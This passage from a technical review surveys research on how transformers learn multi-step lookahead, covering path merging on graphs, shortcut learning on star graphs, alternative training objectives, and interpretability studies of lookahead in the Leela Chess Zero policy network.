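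Saparov and colleagues counted an input as explained by path merging if, for every vertex on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carried that vertex's information to the last position. Path merging explained almost all inputs for the trained networks. As a control, they ran the same analysis on a network with random weights and did not find path merging.

The method discards attention links that are neither merges nor copies from vertices reachable from the start or the goal, so it cannot rule out that the network also uses other mechanisms, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge. The number of forward passes it needs grows with the square of the prompt's length, which limits it to small networks.

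### Merges that fall short of doubling

Path merging doubles the reach only if each merge joins the largest sets available. On the star with branches of eight edges, suppose each vertex's set contains the two vertices before it. The set for vertex 9 then contains 12 and 3. Merging it with the set for 3, which contains 17 and 8, extends the reach of vertex 9 from two hops to four. Merging it with the set for 12, which contains 3 and 17, extends the reach only to three.

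The trained networks made many merges of the smaller kind. Saparov and colleagues explain that nothing in training favoured larger merges. The lookaheads did not line up with powers of two, and the network had more layers than it needed. Six layers of full doubling would handle a lookahead of 32, but the largest in the data was 20, which requires the sets on the path to grow by only about 80% per layer on average.

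This also explains a failure to generalize. When Saparov and colleagues trained the same network only on lookaheads up to 12, it could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger. If it had learned to double its sets at every layer, it would have solved every lookahead up to 20 without further training. But a lookahead of 12 only requires the sets to grow by about 60% per layer, and the network learned to merge only that fast, so it ran out of layers soon after 12.

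### Larger graphs

Saparov and colleagues then kept the network at eight layers and increased the size of the graphs. For each graph size, they trained 14 networks from different random weights, each on 236 million balanced examples. They counted a network as successful if it got at least 99.5% of its training examples right. As the graphs grew, the fraction that succeeded fell almost to zero, and the best test loss among the 14 rose faster and faster.

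Eight layers of doubling could handle a lookahead of 128, so too few layers cannot be the reason. The training budget may be part of the reason. The six-layer network that mastered graphs with 41 vertices was trained on almost four times as many examples, in batches four times as large.

Making the networks bigger did not help either. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, bigger networks were quicker to reach a plateau at a loss of about 1, but no quicker to get from there to a full solution. A network gets a loss of about 1 by guessing among two or three options, so on the plateau it had probably learned only to name a neighbour of the start vertex. Saparov and colleagues ran this test at one graph size, with four networks per model size, and did not directly test whether much bigger networks could learn much larger graphs.

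The difficulty was much the same when each edge was written as a sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and when the model was a standard left-to-right network with the position encoding that most current models use.

The difficulty also remained when the network could write out its search. In one version, the network had to predict the next vertex of a depth-first search, which takes very little lookahead. Three-layer networks could learn this at every graph size tested, but needed more training on larger graphs. Bigger networks learned it from fewer examples, but used more computation overall. So part of the difficulty seems to come from the size of the graph, regardless of how far the network has to look ahead. Saparov and colleagues did not find out why, and suggest trying larger models, looped transformers or training that moves from easy to hard examples.

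### When the data reward a shortcut

Ye and colleagues showed how training data can keep a network from learning to search at all. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices. The network received the whole graph as a matrix and had to predict, for every pair of vertices, whether a path connects them. It classified every pair correctly on nearly all unseen random graphs.

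Then they tested it on two separate chains of ten vertices each, and on two separate *cliques* of ten, in which every vertex has an edge to every other. Accuracy fell almost to zero. The longest distance in these graphs is nine hops, which two layers can cover if each layer triples the reach. More layers and an extensive search over training settings did not fix the problem.

The network was counting the number of edges at each vertex, or its *degree*. In random graphs, high-degree vertices usually belong to the same large connected group, so guessing that two of them are connected works well. This heuristic fails on the two cliques, where every vertex has the same high degree, and on the two chains, where every vertex except the ends has two edges, because degree does not show which clique or chain a vertex is in.

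Ye and colleagues analyzed how this happens in their simplified network, the Disentangled Transformer. When the weights treat all vertex names alike, the part of the attention score that compares the neighbours of vertices $i$ and $k$ has the form

$$a \cdot (\text{number of shared neighbours}) + b \cdot \deg(i)\,\deg(k),$$

where each vertex counts as its own neighbour. The term with $a$ does the search, because vertices that share a neighbour are at most two hops apart. The term with $b$ is the degree shortcut, which ignores where the edges lead. Training sets the sizes of $a$ and $b$.

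The loss function in their analysis turns a pair's total score $z$ into a probability of being connected, $\phi(z) = 1 - e^{-z}$, leaving out a scaling constant. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is then

$$1 \ \text{ for an unconnected pair}, \qquad 1 - \frac{1}{\phi(z)} \ \text{ for a connected pair}.$$

An unconnected pair always pushes its score down with the same force. A connected pair pushes its score up with a force that shrinks as the score rises, from almost 100 at $z = 0.01$ to about 0.05 at $z = 3$.

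If every connected pair in the training data is close enough for the network to find by searching, the search gives all these pairs high scores, and they no longer push $b$ up. The shortcut also gives positive scores to pairs in separate parts of a graph, and those pairs keep pushing $b$ down until it reaches zero. But if some connected pairs are too far apart for the search, it gives them a score of zero, and only the shortcut can raise it. These pairs push $b$ up strongly, and the network learns to count degrees.

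The proof assumes this loss function and nonnegative weights that treat all names alike. Training without these constraints went much as the proof predicts. In a one-layer network, both terms grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 steps, and then the search term became dominant and the shortcut shrank. When Ye and colleagues removed all graphs with a diameter above 3, the largest diameter one layer can handle, the search term ended up with nearly all the weight.

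The same change fixed the original failure. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained only on random graphs with a diameter of up to 9 solved the two-chain test and did better on the cliques. The simplified network still solved the two-chain test when a small share of its training graphs had diameters too large for it to handle.

Training on graphs that are too easy also limits how far a network learns to search. A one-layer network trained only on graphs with diameters up to 2 learned to search short distances but failed on longer chains that one layer could have handled. It needed graphs at its limit to learn to use its full reach. The network that Saparov and colleagues trained on lookaheads up to 12 had a similar problem, since its six layers could have searched much further than any training example required.

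### When search advances one layer at a time

The best example of one-step search along a chain in the prompt comes from *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025), which trained a 12-layer network on short programs with lines such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`. The network had to output the value of the variable named on the last line. That value was one to four hops away, and the programs also contained distractor chains of variables. The network got over 99.9% of unseen programs right.

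To see how the network found the value, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the end of the chain and swapped vectors between the original and changed runs, one position and layer at a time. In layers 6 to 9, the number moved along the chain, from the line that defines it to the line that refers to that line, and so on. In layer 10, the network matched the number to the variable in the question.

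The evidence is weaker for the longest chains. In four-hop programs, the trace disappeared after the second line of the chain. Merging could cause this, because if the question's position already had a pointer to the second line, the number could move straight from that line to the question. The experiment only followed the number, so it would not reveal such a pointer. But the trace would also disappear if the number took several routes at once, each too weak to detect.

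This network also kept a shortcut. Long chains tended to begin on the first line of the program, so early in training the network learned to answer with the number on that line, which raised its accuracy from 12% to 56%. After it learned to follow chains, an early layer still copied that number to the last position, and the chain search overrode it when it was wrong.

Some networks find paths by comparing coordinates for edges, rather than by one-step search or doubling. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks to output shortest paths in undirected graphs with up to ten vertices, and the networks were right about 99% of the time. The first layer gives each edge coordinates, which tend to be similar for edges close together in the graph. The second layer looks up the edges at the current vertex and the edges at the goal, and chooses the pair with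 the closest coordinates. The coordinates resemble those that *spectral* methods compute from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph.

Cohen and colleagues wrote this method as an ordinary program, and it found the shortest path in 99.3% of the test cases. During training, the network learned paths of three vertices, four vertices and more at the same time, whereas a network learning a hop-by-hop search would probably learn the shorter ones first. The method is approximate, and the network made most of its mistakes on graphs with many paths of nearly the same length. On a star with long branches, the edges at the centre are almost equally far from the goal, so small errors in the coordinates would lead to the wrong branch.

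The table compares the number of layers in each network with the number of layers one-step search would have needed for the longest distance that network learned.

| Network | Layers | Longest search | Layers needed at one hop each | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanford and colleagues | 6 | 16 hops | 17 | doubling |
| Saparov and colleagues | 6 | lookahead 20 | 20 | path merging |
| Ye and colleagues, standard transformer | 2 | 9 hops | 8 | tripling or counting degrees, depending on the data |
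| Cohen and colleagues | 2 | 9 edges | 9 | distances between edges |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | 6 | lookahead 7 | 7 | one hop per layer, then merging |
| Wu and colleagues | 12 | 4 hops | 5 | one hop per layer |

Only the network with more layers than one-step search needs relied on that method. The others had too few layers for it, so they had to learn something faster or fail. Brinkmann's network, which was one layer short, climbed one edge at a time and merged only at the end. This suggests that networks learn to merge only as much as the training distances and the number of layers require.

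The comparison is not controlled, because the networks also differ in their tasks, data and size. A better test would train shallow and deep networks on the same chains and examine how each computes its answer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a way to tell the methods apart, using a task that combines a long series of permutations. The number of steps whose result a probe can read would double with every layer if each layer merged neighbouring stretches, but would grow by a constant amount with one-step search.

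The one-layer-at-a-time pattern also appears when the network has to recall the facts from its weights, as in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. Those networks had 12 layers for at most four hops, so spare layers could also explain the pattern. Merging is much harder with stored facts too, so that experiment is weak evidence of what the same network would do with a graph in its prompt.

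The training data of large language models contain many distances and many shortcuts, and nobody matches them to the number of layers. If a large model followed three or four hops in as many layers, that would not show that it needs 40 layers for 40 hops, because short chains don't require merging paths. It would not show that the model can merge paths either, and the failures on larger graphs suggest that a model may not learn to use its layers even when it has enough of them.

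## Learning lookahead from the final answer alone

The networks in the previous section that learned to merge paths were trained on many distances, so they could learn a method on short chains and extend it to longer ones. Learning is much harder when every training example needs the same long lookahead and the only feedback is on the final answer. Star graphs are a clear example, because only a complete search does better than guessing on them.

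### Partial credit runs out

On the star with two branches of eight edges, a network that spreads its guess evenly over all 17 vertices has a loss of $\ln 17$, about 2.8. If it learns to guess evenly between the start's two neighbours, 11 and 7, which takes one lookup, the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.7. To reduce the loss further, the network has to work out which neighbour leads to the goal, and a partial search doesn't help. For example, three hops back from the goal lead to vertex 17, but nothing about that vertex shows whether its branch begins with 11 or 7.

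In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan showed that this can completely prevent networks from learning to look ahead. They trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 random stars. Each training example listed the edges, the start and the goal, followed by the whole path. The networks learned to reproduce the training paths perfectly, but on new stars of the same shape with $d$ branches, they found the right path about one time in $d$, as often as guessing a branch would.

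The standard way of training language models makes this worse. When the network learns to predict the fifth vertex of a path, its input already contains the correct first four, so it only has to find the edge that leaves the fourth. Every vertex after the first move becomes easy in this way, and learning to predict it no longer trains the network to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. To test for it, they gave trained networks a random neighbour of the start as the first move. The networks nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not the goal was there.

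That leaves the first move, which needs a chain of correct lookups. Suppose each layer could learn any of ten lookups, which return the token one place before the match, two places before it, and so on. Only one of them follows an edge backwards. The seven hops from 9 back to 11 then have ten million possible combinations of lookups, and a single wrong lookup leads to an unrelated vertex. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that under conditions like these, the time needed to learn from the first move alone grows exponentially with the number of lookups in the chain.

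Real attention can blend several candidates, so training still slightly rewards a partly learned chain of lookups. But if each lookup puts a tenth of its weight on the right token, seven in a row pass on only a ten-millionth of the signal, while two in a row pass on a hundredth. Short branches should therefore be much easier to learn.

In *The Belief State Transformer*, Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) proved that once a network has learned the shortcut, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning *parity*, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. For example, the branches of a two-branch star can be drawn as parallel lanes, with one bit at each step deciding whether the lanes run straight on or swap sides. If the goal is at the end of the left lane, the correct first move is on the left when the number of swaps is even and on the right when it is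 odd. If one bit is unknown, both first moves are equally likely to be correct, even when all the other bits are known.

Researchers believe that the number of examples needed to learn parity by gradient descent grows exponentially with the number of bits. But the star with eight-edge branches has only seven possible swaps, which gives 128 patterns. The parity argument therefore explains why difficulty rises so quickly with length, but it does not predict the length at which a given network will fail.

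### One lookahead per model

Xu and colleagues tested how long the branches of a star could get before networks failed. They trained each model to predict only the first move, on stars of one shape with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 branches. They began with branches of three edges. Whenever a model succeeded, they went back to the untrained version (or the original pretrained model) and trained it on branches one edge longer, so no model could learn the method on short branches first.

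To compare stars with different numbers of branches, they converted accuracy into a *skill* score:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k},$$

where $k$ is the number of branches. Guessing a neighbour scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. They credited a model with a lookahead if its skill was higher than chance would produce once in 100,000 tries, for at least one number of branches. This is a weak requirement. With 2,048 test stars and two branches, about 55% accuracy is enough. For the two GPT models, they used only 100 test stars of each shape, and 26% accuracy on stars with ten branches counts as success.

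The table shows the longest lookahead that each model reached. The layer counts for the Qwen models come from Alibaba's published configurations.

| Model | Layers | Training examples | Longest lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 8 | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 2,000 | 5 |
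| GPT-4o | not published | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | not published | none | 5, or 7 with examples in the prompt |

A search that advances one step per layer can use $L$ layers to find the first move towards a goal $L$ edges away. The Qwen models therefore have enough layers for a lookahead of 28 to 64 even without merging paths, but they reached only 3 to 5. Some of their layers probably do other work, such as reading the numbers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. OpenAI does not publish layer counts for its models, so the comparison is less certain for them, but even a 12-layer network would have enough depth for a lookahead of 7.

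Making the small transformer larger did not help. Xu and colleagues also trained versions with 16 and 32 layers, up to eight attention heads, and up to four times the width. All of them failed at a lookahead of 4, and some of the larger ones did worse at 3.

The small transformer learned in two stages. It first learned to name a neighbour of the start, which raised its accuracy to $1/k$. Its accuracy then either jumped to nearly perfect or stayed at $1/k$ as the model began to memorize its training examples. With ten branches, it did not complete even the first stage. The large models handled ten branches easily and failed only in the second stage. GPT-4o solved stars with ten branches of three edges, which have 31 vertices, but failed on two branches of six edges, which have 13.

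The exact limits are less certain than the table suggests. At a lookahead of 5, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect with four or five branches but guessed with two, three or ten. GPT-4o succeeded with every number of branches except four. A lack of layers can hardly explain why a model solves five branches but not two. It seems more likely that the models learned the method in some training runs but not in others.

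Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and no training on the task, since OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for this model. When the prompt included three solved stars that gave only the answers, its average skill was 0.82 at a lookahead of 5 and 0.63 at 6. It was still above chance at 7 but failed at 8. Without examples, its skill at 6 was between 0.10 and 0.23 for all five numbers of branches, below the threshold each time, though only narrowly with ten branches. Together, those scores amount to about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with about 138 from guessing. GPT-5.4 could therefore look six edges ahead some of the time, even though the criterion puts its limit at 5.

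### How the successful networks search

The attention patterns of the small transformer suggest backward chaining. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the last position's attention to the edge list went to edges on the correct branch. In the networks that failed, the share was close to $1/k$, as if attention were spread equally over the $k$ branches. In those that succeeded with three or more branches, it was substantially higher. With four or five branches, the early layers attended to the goal, and later layers attended to edges closer and closer to the start.

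With two branches, even a successful network split its attention about evenly. The researchers suggest that it could follow one branch and choose the other if the goal was not there. They did not test whether changing the attention changed the answer, and they looked only at the last position, so they would have missed any merging at the edge positions. An eight-layer network does not need to merge paths for a lookahead of 3.

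The large models' mistakes suggest the same conclusion. When the researchers tested models on branches longer than those in training, many wrong answers were vertices on the correct branch but too far along it. On the running star, a model might answer 2 or 14 instead of 11. Such answers made up 95% of the errors of Qwen2.5-7B, which had trained only on branches of three edges. A network that had learned to take exactly two hops back would make this mistake on every longer branch.

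The larger models did better. They also solved branches longer than those in training, as well as shorter ones, so they must have learned when to stop. Qwen3-32B stayed above chance up to eight edges, three more than it had trained on. Xu and colleagues give eight as the overall limit, although they also report that GPT-4o went four edges beyond its training length, which would make nine. When they trained the same models directly on branches of six edges, none did better than guessing.

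### Finding a method and carrying it out

Xu and colleagues explain that a network may be able to carry out a long search but never discover how, because the final answer gives it too little to learn from. The models that trained on five edges and then handled eight fit this explanation well.

The researchers also taught the method directly by training models to write out the path from the goal back to the first move, so that each forward pass had to follow only one edge. All the Qwen models learned this in about 20 training updates and were almost perfect with branches of 20 edges. The small transformer learned it on most stars but failed on some with many branches.

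Xu and colleagues then took the small transformer and removed the written vertices one at a time, beginning with the goal. The network had to do more and more of the search latently, until it wrote only the first move. With two branches, it reached perfect accuracy at a lookahead of 6, twice what it had learned from the final answer alone, but at 7 it got every answer wrong. With three or more branches, this training did not get it past a lookahead of 3. They attribute the remaining failures to the network's small size.

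They also cite curriculum training, which mixes easy and hard examples. The six-layer network of Saparov and colleagues learned lookaheads up to 20 from a mix of distances, which shows that training can find a long search. But it doesn't cleanly test whether the shorter examples made the difference, because it was trained on 883 million examples, compared with 100,000 for the small transformer, and each of its positions could attend to all the others.

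Adding shorter examples does not always work, either. Hu and colleagues replaced the goal in some training examples with a vertex partway along the path, so that some goals were nearer. A transformer trained on these examples in the usual way still did poorly.

Alternatively, the networks may have needed more data. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer transformers, each on stars of one fixed shape. They used up to 50 million examples without repeats, 250 times as many different examples as Bachmann and Nagarajan used. In most settings, the networks found the whole path for more than 95% of new stars, and they learned stars with as many as ten branches of four edges. A network trained on two branches of nine edges had not succeeded when the examples ran out.

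This worked only when the training target included the graph as well as the path. When the loss covered the path alone, the same number of examples was not enough. Trainin and colleagues do not know exactly why. One possible reason is that to predict the start and the goal from the edge list, the network must learn to recognize the centre and the ends of the branches, so learning the graph's structure lowers its loss somewhat even before it can search.

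Xu and colleagues argue that more data alone is unlikely to raise their limits, since the models went abruptly from perfect accuracy to guessing as the branches grew. But the networks of Trainin and colleagues plateaued for a long time before jumping to the full solution, so a model that is guessing after a short training run might succeed after a longer one. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, for example, were trained on each of their 2,000 examples only once.

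GPT-4o's fine-tuning used only 100 examples, which seems too few to learn a search from scratch. Before fine-tuning, the model had a skill of 0.57 to 0.77 on branches of three edges, so the training probably strengthened an existing method. If so, its lookahead of 5 is weaker evidence of how well large models discover a search than the small transformer's result is.

Xu and colleagues also note that they tested only star graphs, which contain no hints. Real tasks often have hints that let a model learn part of a solution at a time. They expect the limit to persist in stronger models, since fine-tuning and prompting gave similar limits in the models they could fine-tune. GPT-6 Astra will be an interesting test because it reportedly has a looped design. A network that reuses its layers could learn the backward lookup once instead of separately in each layer, which would leave it fewer combinations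 to search.

### Training objectives with more partial credit

Researchers have made the star task learnable in several ways by changing what the network predicts during training. Most of these changes reward the network for finding vertices near the goal, so it can learn the search one step at a time.

The simplest approach is to reverse the path. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that even networks trained from scratch could learn to write the path from the goal to the start, which takes one lookup per vertex. In another experiment, they kept the forward order but replaced the path in the input with identical blank tokens, which removed the shortcut and forced the network to work out every vertex from the edge list. The networks failed on most star graphs but learned the whole task on some of the easier ones. They learned the vertices near the goal first, as expected if they were building up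 the search backwards.

*Multi-token prediction* gives the network extra output layers that predict tokens further ahead. The model doesn't need these layers after training and can write one token at a time as usual. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers on stars with two branches of four edges each. With half a million examples, predicting one additional token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however many examples they used.

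They worked out why in a simplified two-layer transformer, on stars with two branches of two edges. Suppose that the edges are 3 → 7, 6 → 0, 7 → 2 and 3 → 6, and that the prompt ends with the goal, 0, and then the start, 3. The right first move is 6. The trained network finds it in two steps:

1. In layer 1, each position copies the token before it. The last position gets the goal, 0, and the position of 0 in the edge 6 → 0 gets 6.
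2. In layer 2, the last position looks for the place in the edge list where 0 occurs, and copies the 6 stored there.

This is the first hop of backward chaining. The extra output helps because it has to predict the token after next, which on this star is the goal. The goal always comes right before the last position in the prompt, so layer 1 can lower the loss by copying the previous token even while layer 2 is untrained. Layer 2 then only has to learn to match vertices.

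With ordinary training, layer 1 gets its learning signal only through layer 2, which at first averages over all positions. The answer, 6, appears in the edge list but never right before the last position. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent then pushes layer 1 away from the step it needs to learn, copying the previous token.

The proof fixes some of the weights and trains the layers one after the other. It uses branches of two edges, where the answer is only one hop from the goal, so it shows how a network can learn the first lookup but not a long chain of lookups. However, the researchers saw similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on five branches of four edges.

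Multi-token prediction also becomes less reliable on larger stars. In Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, a network that predicted four tokens at once solved three smaller stars but got only 19.5% right on one with five branches of four edges. Training the network instead to rank tokens by how soon they will appear gave 100% accuracy on all four stars. Ranking may be easier to learn because training rewards a roughly correct order before the network can predict each token's exact position.

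The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues trains two encoders, one that reads the beginning of a sequence from left to right and one that reads the end from right to left. From every pair of a beginning and an ending, the network has to predict the token that follows the beginning and the token that precedes the ending. The output layer receives only the two encoders' summaries, so the summary of the prompt has to contain enough information to trace the path back from the goal.

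When the model writes its answer, the second encoder gets an empty ending, so the first encoder has to search on its own. The model still solved stars with two branches of 19 edges, a much longer lookahead than any Xu and colleagues tested. Without the second encoder or the backward predictions, it went back to guessing.

That success depended partly on the training data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) reports training the Belief State Transformer on a fixed set of 200,000 examples with 100 possible vertex names. Hu and colleagues had used 50 names and generated new stars throughout training. In the harder setting, the model solved stars with two branches of nine edges and stars with five branches of four, but began to fail on stars with seven branches of six.

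Teoh and colleagues' own method solved nearly all the stars of all three shapes. It adds a small network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current vector and the next token. During training, the method applies this step repeatedly along the path, so the vector at the start has to contain information about later vertices. The researchers set the number of repetitions so that the prediction from the start would reach the goal, which requires knowing the path's length in advance. The transformer doesn't need the small network to write its answer. As with the Belief State Transformer, the new training taught the transformer to search in an ordinary forward pass, which next-token training had failed to do.

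*Discrete diffusion* models avoid having to learn most of the lookahead. A diffusion model begins with the whole path blank and fills it in over several forward passes, in any order. Trainin and colleagues found that their model filled in the vertices nearest the goal first and then worked backwards, so each pass had to follow only one edge. It needed far fewer training examples than an ordinary transformer, but about as many when they trained it to output only the first move, which leaves no other blanks to fill.

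When the model had to fill in two vertices per pass on stars with two branches of 19 edges, it still got 99.6% of the vertices right. Accuracy fell to 76% with four vertices per pass and to 36% with eight. A method that fills in one vertex per pass therefore gives a model little practice at following several edges in one pass.

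## Lookahead inside a chess network

Unlike star graphs, chess positions contain hints about which moves are promising, such as an exposed king or an undefended piece. A network that looks one move further will also play a little better, so it can learn lookahead gradually. People built chess networks to play well, not to study search, so any lookahead in them arose in training for a real task.

The input contains only the current position. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are roughly 22 billion ways to play the next seven moves, far too many for the network to apply doubling to every line.

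### The network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many continuations and returns most often to the promising ones. The studies in this section use only the network's *policy*, without the search. The policy gives a probability for every legal move in a position in one forward pass. Without search, a slightly smaller version of the network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is clearly below the best human players but far better than most amateurs.

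Most of the studies examined a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer, a width of 768 and 109 million parameters. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, and each token can attend to all the others. The score for a move depends only on the final vectors for the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Researchers number the layers from 0 to 14.

Leela's engine played games against itself, and the network learned to predict how often the tree search had visited each move. These visit counts give the search's result but not its steps, so the network could have learned either to search internally or to recognize the kinds of position in which a certain move gets the most visits.

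### The third move

The first evidence of internal lookahead came from Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They count each player's turn as one move, so a mate in two takes three moves. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a tiny network with 390,000 parameters found hard. In one of these, White gives up a knight by moving it to g6, which is worthwhile only because Black has to capture it with a pawn and White's rook can then move to h4 with checkmate.

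The researchers made one small change to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn. The change had to make Leela drop the winning move while hardly affecting the tiny network. They then used activation patching, replacing the original position's vector with the altered position's at one square and layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell.

In the early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands became important. Replacing its vector in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the vector of the most sensitive square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. After layer 12, the landing square of the first move mattered most.

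Much of this transfer goes through a single attention head, L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12), which often moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the one attention weight for that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

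Other heads attend along the paths that pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly through the layers. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from reading the rook's landing square from any square except the one it came from. Across all piece types, this blocking lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, which suggests that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece would do after a future move.

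Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the network's vectors, given the first move's landing square. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

These figures come from positions chosen to show lookahead. Leela had solved all the puzzles, and the opponent's reply was nearly always obvious. In 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. When the two squares differed, the effects were weaker, and the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per position, so they claim that the network looks ahead, but not that it searches, by which they mean comparing different lines.

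### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated these tests on the same network for the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect varied widely. It was largest when the opponent had just captured on the square where the player's previous move landed. The seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than a probe on a network with random weights. The evidence for lookahead is good at five moves but marginal at seven.

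The probes could also find the opponent's moves, but replacing the vectors at the squares of those moves had no clear effect of its own. The network may use this information less directly.

Cruz tested whether the network considers more than one line on 609 puzzles where Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and strongly predicted how both lines would continue. Disrupting the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other, as expected if the lines compete. The attention head L12H12 seemed to carry information along each line separately. The evidence is thin, because the groups of puzzles that Cruz plots contain only 36 to 111 examples each, and in some hand-made positions with two mates, the head also carried information from one line to the other.

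### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

A network can represent the right future moves and still play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek applied the network's output step to the vectors after each layer to see which move it would have chosen there. They found thousands of *forgotten puzzles*, in which a middle layer ranked the right move first but the final layer did not.

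They then repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The third move's square again had an outsized effect, and so did the single weight in L12H12. Probes found the third move's square up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so the last feedforward step must have displaced it.

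The moves that disappear are mostly aggressive. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they added a fixed vector in layer 13 that reduced the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the vector raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%.

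The training target doesn't explain the forgotten puzzles, because when the researchers ran Leela's usual training search on them, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. A bias towards safety clearly makes the network fail some puzzles, but it's less certain that the bias always does so by suppressing lookahead the network has already completed. Adding the same vector also let the network solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, and puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves.

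### Mates in one to five

BT4, a newer Leela network, also has 15 layers but is wider, with vectors of 1,024 numbers and 32 heads per layer. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it solves puzzles with a forced checkmate, using one forward pass per move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) tested the same network again, counting a puzzle as solved only if the network's top choice kept the forced mate at every turn.

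| Mate in | Moves by both players | Lin and colleagues | Miłosz and colleagues | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 97.0% | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 5 | 89.0% | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.6% | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 9 | 70.7% | 58.0% | 75% |

The last column is a rough estimate from the second set of results. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, so dividing 58.0% by 77.2% gives the chance of finding the first move, if the remaining positions are about as hard as other mates in four. The figures for five moves are the least certain. Miłosz and colleagues report a lower score even though they left out the longer mates that Lichess files under the same label, which should have made the set easier.

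Accuracy falls steadily as the mates get longer, without the sudden drops seen on star graphs. The network may not be looking nine moves ahead in most mates in five, because the right first move is often a check or a sacrifice next to the enemy king, which a network can find without calculating the whole line.

Some of the failures have little to do with depth. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave that move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When they removed White's own pawn on g2, which seems unrelated to the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%.

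Training also affects the score. Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 through self-play without search for about 2,000 steps, and its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to about 81% with the same number of layers. In 71% of its failures, the original network had ranked the right move second. The extra training fixed failures like these, but none in which the original network had given the right move a probability below about 5%. It therefore seems to have re-ranked moves the network had already found rather than taught it to look further ahead.

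### How many layers each move takes

Cruz found that L12H12 copies information from the squares of the third, fifth and, in some puzzles, seventh moves directly to the first move's square, all in layer 12. This doesn't fit a network that works backwards one move per layer, in which information about the fifth move would reach the first move's square through the squares in between, over several layers. In some five-move puzzles, L12H12 also copies information from the fifth move's square to the third's. From there, the information could not reach the first move's square until layer 13, but the direct copy makes this unnecessary.

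One square collects several later moves at once, so the mechanism isn't doubling either, at least at this stage. The landing squares play a similar role to the edge positions in a listed graph, since they hold pieces of a line before the network has chosen its first move.

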